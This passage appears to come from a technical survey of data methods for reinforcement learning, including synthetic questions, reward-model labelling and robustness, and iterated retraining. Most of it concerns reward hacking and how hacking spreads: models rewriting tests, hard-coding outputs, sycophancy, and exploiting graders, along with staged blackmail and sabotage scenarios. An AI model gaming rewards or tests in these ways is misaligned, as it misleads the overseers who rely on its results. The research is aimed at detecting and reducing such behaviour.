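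A model's attempts can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a question asks for a car's average speed when it drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The answer is 40 km/h, because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed, but it is tempting to average the two speeds and answer 45. If a model answers 45 in 60% of attempts and 40 in the rest, the majority answer is wrong 75% of the time with 11 attempts and 98% of the time with 101. Adding attempts makes the majority answer more likely to be the one the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

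If the generator makes the same mistake, it writes 45 as the reference and the question passes the check. The verifier then gives no points for the correct answer, 40, so training makes the mistake more common. A different model might make the same mistake, but a program that calculates the journey time would not.

### Filtering by difficulty

Difficulty filters keep the questions that the policy answers correctly some of the time. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, built a full procedure around this idea, which starts from only a description of the task and its input and output formats:

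1. A language model derives keywords from the description, and a search program retrieves relevant passages from a library such as Wikipedia.
2. The language model writes 500 questions based on the passages. It answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the reference.
3. The policy attempts every question once. The language model writes harder versions of those it solved and easier versions of those it missed.
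4. The policy attempts each question several more times. The program selects the 500 with the lowest success rates above zero and ranks questions that the policy never solved last, alongside those it always solved.

Training Qwen 2.5 7B on these questions with GRPO raised its score on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, from 62.5% to 91.7%. Training on 500 human-written questions gave 91.2%. On MedQA, a test based on medical exams, the model scored 61.9% after training on synthetic questions and 64.4% after training on human-written ones. Skipping the rewriting step lowered the GSM8K score to 89.1%, and selecting the questions with the lowest success rates, including those with a rate of zero, lowered it to 90.7%.

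A difficulty filter can favour tasks that reward cheating. Ranking unsolved questions last removes many that are impossible or have a wrong reference answer, but it misses those where the policy sometimes matches the wrong reference. Suppose the policy answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time, and the reference is the mistake it makes the other 5%. The measured pass rate is then 5%, so the question looks hard but solvable and ranks near the top. The faulty median task would also rank high, because one function in eight passed.

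### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among a model's answers both to set reference answers and to filter questions by difficulty. One copy of a language model wrote maths questions, and another answered each one ten times. The most common answer became the reference, and the question went into training only if between three and seven answers matched it. The question writer's reward was highest when about half of the answers matched.

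Huang and colleagues checked the reference answers against GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct, on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The references' accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions also got harder. A fixed version of the answering model got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third's.

The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over these three rounds, so training on partly wrong references still helped. The score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round. Smaller models' scores began to fall earlier.

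In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced part of this decline to questions with no valid answer, for example because a condition was missing or two conditions contradicted each other. They had GPT-5.6 Sol assess samples from five rounds of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was only 27.6% among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter. The filter removes clear questions that the model answers consistently, while a defective question can easily split the answers enough to stay in. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality because it also removes questions on which the model's answers agree very little.

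Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other while keeping their subject and difficulty as similar as possible. The model averaged 46.5 on seven maths benchmarks after training on the unrepaired version and 49.9 after training on the repaired one.

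They then trained the answering model to label a question invalid when it found a flaw, and penalised the question writer whenever more than half of the sampled responses gave that label. A further check discouraged repeated types of question. After ten rounds, the new system scored 5.8 points above the starting model, and R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. The new system no longer used a stronger model once the rounds began, but it had learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled.

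## Training the reward model on broader inputs

Unlike the policy, a reward model needs two answers to each new prompt and a label marking the better one. These comparisons help only if most of the labels are correct.

### What wrong labels do

Developers can have people or a stronger language model compare the two answers, or they can construct the pair so that they know in advance which is better. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and people disagree. A language model is cheaper, but its mistakes enter the training data.

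The harm from labelling mistakes depends on whether they are random. Suppose readers would prefer answer A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2 points, and a labeller reverses 20% of its decisions at random. A then wins 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12% = 73% of the comparisons, so the fitted lead shrinks to about 1 point, but A still ranks higher. If the labeller instead favours the longer answer whenever the topic is grief, the reward model learns to give longer answers on that topic higher scores, and more comparisons from the same labeller reinforce that preference.

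*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google and Emory University, shows that training on faulty labels is equivalent to training on correct ones in which each labelled pair counts β times, where β is how often that label occurs in the faulty data divided by how often it should occur. If people would choose answer B only 2% of the time and the labeller reverses a fifth of its decisions, about 21% of the labels favour B, so each of those labels counts more than ten times as much as it should.

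They also measured the effect by training a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on three existing datasets and then adding pairs made with the help of PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from each dataset.

| Added to the dataset's own pairs | Question answering | General requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
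| Pairs labelled by a language model | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Best and worst of several answers, by an existing judge's scores | 60.9% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| One answer to a "good" instruction, one to a "bad" instruction | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Pairs made with RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Adding pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L made the reward model worse on all three datasets, and the same happened with two other small Google models. Today's models probably label better than PaLM 2-L, but labels can evidently be bad enough that a developer would do better without the extra data.

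### Writing an answer to order

RMBoost avoids the labelling step by deciding the label before the second answer is written. A language model writes one answer to a prompt. The program then chooses whether the second answer should be better or worse, and the model rewrites the first answer accordingly, following a list of qualities such as relevance and completeness. To make a summary worse, the model might leave out a main point and get a detail wrong. A language model can then check the pairs and discard doubtful ones.

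The method relies on the fact that damaging an answer on request is easier than comparing two finished answers that differ in several ways. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of qualities with a plain request for a good or bad answer, accuracy on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, which cancelled the whole gain. Skipping the final check lowered accuracy by only about half a point. The choice of generator also affected question-answering accuracy, which was 66.0% when GPT-4 wrote the pairs and 63.3% when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote them, slightly below the result with no added pairs.

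A constructed pair can be labeled correctly and still train the reward model to favor the wrong feature. In the question-answering data, RMBoost's better answers tended to be longer than its worse ones, much as in the original data, so the new pairs did not correct a preference for length. The held-out pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so a bias present in both, such as this one, would not have lowered the measured accuracy.

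RMBoost widens the range of answers to existing prompts. Since it needs no existing labels, a developer could also run it on generated prompts about new topics, provided that the model writing the answers can distinguish better answers from worse ones on those topics. For example, a model that can't distinguish sound tax advice from unsound advice can't reliably write a worse version of a sound answer.

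### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM* (short for "robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses existing answers to target the shortcut described earlier, in which a reward model scores an answer without regard to the prompt.

One way to broaden the reward model's training data is to combine each prompt's two answers with the two answers from each of two other prompts, chosen at random. These six answers form 15 pairs. One pair is the original comparison. Eight pairs contain an answer written for the prompt and an answer written for a different one, and the answer written for the prompt is labeled the better one. In the remaining six, both answers were written for other prompts, and the pair is labeled a tie.

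Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and one borrowed answer is a well-formatted guide to tax returns. The tax guide loses to both egg answers, even the worse one. It may have won its original comparison because of its formatting, but now the same formatting also appears in a losing answer. In the original data, about 60% of the winning answers were the longer ones, while in the enlarged data the lengths were much more balanced. Ties also discourage the reward model from favouring a style. Liu and colleagues' model takes two answers together and gives the probability that one is better. On a tie, its loss is 0.69 if it gives even odds and 1.13 if it gives one answer an 88% chance.

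Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model over half of them and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs expanded the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat prompts, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label answers for training a policy with DPO. The policy trained with the robust reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for the other policy, and its answers were 29% shorter. The ordinary win rate rose much less, from 41.1% to 43.3%, so the main benefit was a similar win rate with shorter answers.

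The experimenters also planted an error in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the winning answers. They later added the phrase at random to some of a policy's answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than the robust one did. This is direct evidence that the method weakens a shared error, because the phrase had nothing to do with quality and the experimenters knew where it was.

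The method widens the range of answers that the reward model sees with each prompt, without adding new prompts or answers. A developer could easily extend it to generated prompts, since each would need only one answer of its own and no human label. However, the resulting pairs would mainly teach the model to recognize relevance. For a question about cooking eggs, an answer about eggs is labeled better than one about tax whether or not its cooking time is correct, so these labels can't help the model tell good advice on a new topic from bad.

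### Searching for answers the judge misranks

The methods so far produce pairs without looking for the judge's actual mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to find them:

1. They train a policy to write answers of the kind people preferred. At each step it proposes its most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program picks one that keeps the reward model's score low while the text stays fluent. The result should be a good answer with a bad score.
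2. They train a second policy on the same comparisons with every preference reversed, and steer it towards high scores. This should produce bad answers that score well.
3. They keep a new good answer if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer if it scores above the original good one.
4. They add these pairs to the training data with the correct labels and train the reward model again from scratch.

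They applied this search only to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs have the most influence. On a dataset of 42,537 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, this added about 4,250 pairs. Liu and colleagues' method produced about 340,000 pairs on the same dataset.

As a test, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter test answers by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than that of an ordinary reward model or one trained with borrowed answers, though it did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs in each, these differences could be due to chance. Gemini rated answers from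 policies trained against the retrained model as no more harmful than before, and as less harmful when PPO was used.

This approach broadens the range of answers but leaves the prompts unchanged. Its labels assume that steering an answer towards a different score doesn't change whether the answer is good. If pushing a good answer towards a low score makes it worse, the low score is correct and the reward model is trained on a wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the answers still belonged to their intended class, and they suggest that people could label the answers in practice.

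*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a related search in which a policy is trained with reinforcement learning to write poor, unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores highly. Adding these answers to the training data made reward models harder to hack and led to better policies. The paper also reports that Liu and colleagues' borrowed answers were effective.

Developers who already know which hacks to look for don't need a search. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each consisting of a sound answer and a hacked version, and finds severe failures on some of the 13 types of hack. To address these failures, it directly edits the weights w that the reward model uses to compute a score, w · h, from its hidden representation h. The method uses a small set of example pairs to find the directions in h that distinguish hacked answers from sound ones,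 then subtracts from w its component along those directions. Moving an answer's representation in one of these directions then no longer changes its score. The edit beat fine-tuning baselines without reducing general accuracy, but it needs examples of the hacks it removes, so it cannot replace broader data when the errors are still unknown.

### Hardening against damaged text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, group reward models with other models that score text, such as those that rank search results. All of them fail in the same observable way, by scoring a worse text above a better one after someone alters the worse text.

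This view supplies cheap labels. Swapping letters at random or inserting an unrelated sentence shouldn't improve an answer, so the altered copy y′ should not score higher than the original y. Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. A copy that scores no higher than the original adds no penalty, while one that scores 0.5 points higher adds 0.25w. The strongest version combined three kinds of alteration with small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the network. Training on paraphrases, which should score the same as the original, gave little protection, so it was left out.

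The tests used a reward model with 3 billion parameters and 100 prompts. For the first three rows of the table, an attack succeeded if it raised a rejected answer's score above the chosen answer's within 512 editing steps. For the last row, any increase in the chosen answer's score counted as a success.

| Alteration | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
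| Word swaps guided by the model's own gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| An unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Most of the editing attacks still succeeded against the hardened model, but they took longer. Attacks using plausible substitutions, which the model had not trained on, needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons was nearly the same, at 62.9% compared with 63.3%. Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against another, which suggests that developers need many kinds of altered answers as well as a large number of them.

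Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size, and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the policies' answers to prompts from Arena-Hard and WildBench. With the stronger of two KL penalties, the policy trained against the moderately hardened model won 46.1% of comparisons with the policy trained against the ordinary model, lost 39.9%, and tied the rest. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3% wins and 42.6% losses. Both differences were statistically significant. The policies trained against hardened models also stayed closer to the starting model.

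Tamber and colleagues interpret this as reduced reward hacking. The evidence is suggestive, but they did not track the true reward during training, and a language model judged the outputs. The weaker penalty lets the policy move further, so one might expect a larger advantage there if resistance to hacking were the main benefit, but the advantage was slightly smaller. A more heavily hardened reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one but trained equally good policies, which is another sign that fixed tests are a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

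The altered copies add variety only to the answers, not to the prompts. The policies were trained on the same prompts as the reward models, so the experiment does not show how well a reward model trained on these copies would score answers on new topics.

### Pre-training on a wide synthetic corpus

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of both prompts and answers, on a far larger scale. Its method, POLAR, first trains the reward model to tell whether the same language model wrote two texts, a task that requires no opinion about their quality.

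A program cuts an opening passage from the kind of text used to train language models and picks two models at random from a pool of 184. One model continues the passage twice, giving A₁ and A₂, and the other continues it once, giving B. The reward model compares two texts at a time, and the loss is

−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B) ),

which falls as the two texts by the same model score higher together than the mixed pair. The label is always right, because the program knows who wrote what. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens this way, almost all of them continuations of ordinary text and about 1% answers to instructions.

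A second, much smaller stage adds human judgement. People rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst answer is. During reinforcement learning, every prompt needs a reference answer, and the policy gets a high score by writing something similar to it.

Dou and colleagues trained a policy, InternLM3 8B, against versions of the 7-billion-parameter reward model with parts of the method removed. The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks.

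| Reward model | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only, no reference answers | 59.7 |
| Human rankings with reference answers | 60.8 |
| Synthetic pre-training, then human rankings with reference answers | 63.2 |

The synthetic corpus accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. Reward models trained without it were competitive on fixed comparisons and fell behind only when a policy trained against them. The policy scored 56.4 when it imitated the reference answers directly, so the gain did not come simply from seeing good answers. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the full method raised the policy's maths score from 83.1 to 85.2 and its coding score from 74.4 to 79.6.

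These results don't show whether POLAR delays over-optimisation, because Dou and colleagues report no curves of the judge's score against the true reward. POLAR also needs a reference answer for every new prompt, so a developer who generates 100,000 prompts for the policy must obtain 100,000 references. Dou and colleagues suggest that an answer to a different prompt with similar reasoning might serve as a reference, but they had only begun to test this.

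### Retraining as the policy changes

Even when a reward model is trained on broad data, the policy's answers move away from that data during reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues made a similar point about eva's prompts when they called for continual retraining of the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a gold model labels the pairs, a new reward model trains on them, and a policy trains against it for 6,000 steps. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy, 70 million in most of the reward models and 7 billion in the gold model.

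In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence when Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the original model, however they combined the data. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most of the gains came in the first three. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

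Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. Some of that gain may come from the extra data, since the model had four times as much by the end and Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons help. But a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number, so that improvement must come from the fresher answers. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the latest one.

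Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved. A better reward model may therefore not be enough to fix a policy that has already learned bad behaviors and lost much of the variety in its answers.

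The prompts in this procedure stay the same from round to round, so retraining broadens only the range of answers. Wolf and colleagues compared two ways of sampling a fixed number of old comparisons, and the one that guaranteed every prompt appeared exactly once helped only slightly. But all the prompts came from one collection, so the result is weak evidence about the value of new topics.

### When judge and policy drift together

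In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the labels always came from the same outside gold model. To spend less on retraining, developers may let the judge or the policy itself supply the new labels. Wang and colleagues warn that the judge and policy can then adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

Wolf and colleagues describe a condition, performative stability, that helps explain the danger. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the answers of the policy it produced yields the same reward model. They point out that repeated retraining need not reach such a state, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. A stable reward model trained on correct labels is as accurate as its design allows on the answers the policy actually writes, but one trained on labels it generated itself can be wrong about those answers and still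 be stable.

In the gardening example, the judge adds 1.0 point for "Great question!" on gardening questions, although readers would deduct 0.4. If the judge labels new pairs of answers that differ only in this phrase, it picks the answer with the phrase 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to those labels learns the same bonus of 1.0, and further rounds would repeat the error indefinitely. If people label the pairs instead, they pick the answer without the phrase 60% of the time, and retraining on their labels corrects the judge.

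Wang and colleagues conclude that such a loop needs human preference data from outside. They cite URPO, which trains a single model as both policy and judge and often failed to develop a reliable judge from self-generated rewards alone. They also recommend adversarial schemes such as APO, which trains the reward model against the policy's latest answers without needing new human labels at every step. One method's failures don't prove that outside labels are always necessary, but the gardening example shows why more rounds cannot replace them.

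An outside label corrects the judge only where the labeller doesn't make the same mistake. People who favour long answers will pass that preference on to the judge, however often the developers consult them. A second language model used as the labeller may also share many of the judge's mistakes, particularly if both learned from similar data.

Outside labels also provide less evidence about a habit once it has spread, because fewer pairs of answers differ in it. If 94% of the policy's gardening answers contain the phrase, only about 113 of 1,000 random pairs will have it in one answer and not the other. People would choose the answer without it in about 68 of those, a margin that chance alone would produce roughly one time in 25. If the phrase appears in 99% of answers, only 20 pairs are informative. The original policy used it in 10% of answers, which gives 180 informative pairs per 1,000,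 so keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds preserves evidence that the latest policy no longer generates. Developers who suspect a particular habit can also delete the phrase from a copy of each answer and ask people to compare the two versions, which makes every pair informative.

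## Whether hacking and its correction carry over to new contexts

A policy uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so both reward hacks and good behaviour learned on some prompts can appear on others.

### From number puzzles to ordinary code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle that is easy to cheat on. The policy receives two short files. One contains some numbers, a target, and a blank for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once to reach the target (for example, 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57). The other contains the test that checks the expression. The policy returns edited versions of both files and earns the reward if the returned test passes. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything. A separate program, which is not used in training, gives the exact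 true reward by checking the expression against the original puzzle.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then tried fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the returned test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation, but Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

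To test whether hacking carried over, three of the trained models attempted ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model flagged solutions that hard-coded the expected outputs. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the hard-coded share rose from 4% before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

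A drop in honest passes during training would also raise these shares, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The number of honest passes would have to fall by about 94% for that alone to raise the share from 4% to 41%.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward, because rewriting a test and hard-coding an output are different ways of cheating. This conclusion may be too strong, because the HumanEval prompts kept the puzzle's layout, with a solution file, a test file and a statement that only passing the test would earn a reward. The language model that flagged cheating also checked only for hard-coding, so it would have missed any other kind.

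Penalizing cheating on the puzzles also reduced hacking on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues lowered the reward for a cheating answer from 1 to as little as 0.25. As the penalty grew, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, though the HumanEval rate was still five times what it had been before training. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so cheating remained the best option on any puzzle the policy could not solve.

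Every prompt used for reinforcement learning here contained the same loophole. A more varied set might have included coding tasks scored on hidden tests, where hard-coding fails. The HumanEval results therefore show how far a hack spreads when nothing in training discourages it, and they may overstate how far it would spread if only a small part of a varied set contained the loophole.

### Hacks learned from examples

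School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, teaches hacking by demonstration. Each request includes the evaluation method, and the sample answer exploits that method instead of doing the task. The tasks are harmless, but Taylor and colleagues found that models trained on them went on to show misaligned behaviour.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, combined this dataset with a similar one to study how far the habit carries over from one system prompt to others. In one training example, the user lists five tests and asks for a function that recognises palindromes. The sample answer checks only for the five strings in those tests. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on such examples, always with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then tested the models on short Python problems and counted solutions that passed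 the visible test but failed hidden ones.

Changing the system prompt made practically no difference to how often the two models hacked. Qwen3-4B hacked 69.0% of the problems under the training prompt and an average of 69.5% under other system prompts, which included a noir detective persona and a string of random characters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87.9% and 87.1%.

When the training prompt described an unusual character, the habit carried over less to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's default persona, the one it adopts without a system prompt, also influences its behaviour in other roles. If so, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default would change behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distant role would mostly change behaviour in that role.

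Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance by running 10,000 web texts through the model under each system prompt, averaging its hidden states at the end of the input, and comparing the result with the average for no system prompt. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, a greater distance went with a larger gap between the habit's rate under the training prompt and its rate elsewhere. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

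An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave a model a system prompt telling it to play a competitive character, and trained it to answer web texts as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it to hack under the competitive prompt. The gap between that prompt and the others was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 34.6 without the first step.

### Hacks learned by reinforcement under one system prompt

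Zhao and colleagues also tested a hack that the model found on its own during training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems, using a grader that gave full marks to any answer that defined its own testing function, as long as that function ran without an error. The system prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. After training, they measured how often the model hacked under this prompt and three others, one of which told it not to reward hack. The table gives these rates, along with the model's accuracy on the real tests under the programmer prompt.

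| Training | Hacking: programmer | Hacking: no system prompt | Hacking: helpful assistant | Hacking: told not to hack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

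With plain GRPO, the policy hacked about as often when told not to as under the training prompt. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, strict instructions nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5. Instructions that restrain a finished model may have little effect on a model that is directly rewarded for hacking during training.

The persona-preserving penalty is a KL penalty computed under a different prompt from the one used for the task:

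loss = GRPO loss under the programmer prompt + w · KL(π ‖ π₀) under no system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues set w to 0.05. The penalty applies only to new behavior that appears without a system prompt, yet hacking also disappeared under the programmer prompt. A policy that treated the two prompts separately would have kept hacking under the programmer prompt, so the correction must have carried over.

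The correction did not carry over in the same way when the model learned from demonstrations. With a similar penalty, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B hacked 10.7% of the time under other prompts but still 74.2% of the time under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the hack directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the hack before the reward can reinforce it.

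The ordinary KL penalty suppressed hacking just as well, so the new penalty's advantage is in accuracy. Under the programmer prompt, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the new penalty, but the standard deviations across runs were 3.8 and 1.8 points.

Inoculation prompting is meant to confine a hack to one context. During training, developers tell the policy about a loophole and encourage the policy to use it, then remove this instruction. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, this almost eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the hack often persisted. The models and tasks differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, but the method evidently can't be relied on to confine a hack to one context.

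All of Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests kept the same type of problem, and each problem still included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the task changes as well.

### A habit can spread and still look rare

The goblin habit described earlier is an example from a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward favouring creatures applied only when the system prompt asked for a "Nerdy" personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

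The same proportional rise in the odds of a habit can produce very different absolute changes. If training multiplies the odds by four under every prompt, a habit that appears in 10% of answers under one prompt rises to 31%, while one that appears in 0.1% of answers under another rises to 0.4%. A developer who looked only at the second prompt might dismiss the change.

The real difference was about as large. In ChatGPT, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. To find out whether a habit is spreading, developers need to compare its rate with the rate before training, using enough responses to measure a rare event.

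### Good behaviour learned in one field

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with synthetic conversations about health, in which a grader rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing.

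The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less reward hacking, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136. This is a large improvement for so little data on such a different subject, although the model still hacks plenty of the time.

A further comparison separated the effect of the prompts from that of the rewards, using conversations from twelve fields, including law, education and engineering. The model improved significantly on 7 of 10 representative tests when the grader rewarded the beneficial traits, but on none when it rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions in the same conversations. So in this experiment, adding varied prompts achieved little unless the reward also changed. However, the new prompts made up only 5% of the data, and a larger share might have had some effect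 without the change in reward.

How well a correction spreads also depends on how similar the exploits are. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), needlessly long answers, and gaming of coding tests. Training a model to game coding tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to be sycophantic raised its gaming of coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

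The researchers also trained an auditor to detect hacking and used it to reduce hacking. The table compares an auditor trained on a different exploit with an auditor trained on all three.

| Exploit | Without the method | Trained on a different exploit | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 42.1% (long answers) | 39.2% |
| Answer length | 347 tokens | 178 tokens (sycophancy) | 165 tokens |
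| Code gaming | 61.3% | 48.2% (sycophancy) | 21.4% |

Training on sycophancy alone achieved more than 90% of the reduction in length exploitation that training on all three exploits did, and training on length alone did the same for sycophancy. For code gaming, training on sycophancy achieved only a third of the reduction from training on all three. An auditor trained to detect either sycophancy or length exploitation could also detect the other fairly well, but transfer to or from code gaming was not much better than chance.

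Good behaviour may not last if later training rewards bad behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, several stages of character training and then trained them on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The models still learned to hack, both on impossible coding tasks and on tasks from School of Reward Hacks.

### Unused tools and varied system prompts

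Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing a prompt's setting while keeping the user's message the same. The original reinforcement-learning prompts covered many topics, but in nearly all of them a user made a harmful request or tried to get round the model's safeguards, usually with no system prompt or a short one. The researchers made new versions by adding definitions of tools the model could call and writing longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for answering the user's message.

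Kutasov and colleagues mixed these versions with the originals and trained an early form of Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tested it in staged scenarios where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model improved faster on these tests when its training included the altered prompts. They plot the effect over training and describe it as "small but significant", although they call the reduction in misconduct substantial in their introduction.

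The result is interesting because the tests involved independent action and the training prompts did not. But the tests measured misconduct in staged scenarios, not whether the policy was exploiting a reward model. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

The experiment also added tools and system prompts together, so it cannot show which one helped. Some of the new system prompts described situations in which complying with the harmful request might be acceptable. That made the prompts harder as well as more varied, and the extra difficulty might account for part of the gain.

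Another experiment in the same paper suggests that improving the answers can matter more than improving the prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Claude on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, which reduced misconduct on the staged tests to about 1%. The rate was 2% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the prompts, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% when they skipped the step in which it rewrote the answers. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

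*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) finds that models' refusals in chat do not reliably carry over to tool calls. It uses 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three to compare what models do in chat with what they do when they can act, and it counts only requests that the model had actually refused in chat. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports substantially more violations with tools, even for prompts that models fully refused without them. A developer who trains and tests only in chat could easily miss these failures.

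### The same training in a different environment

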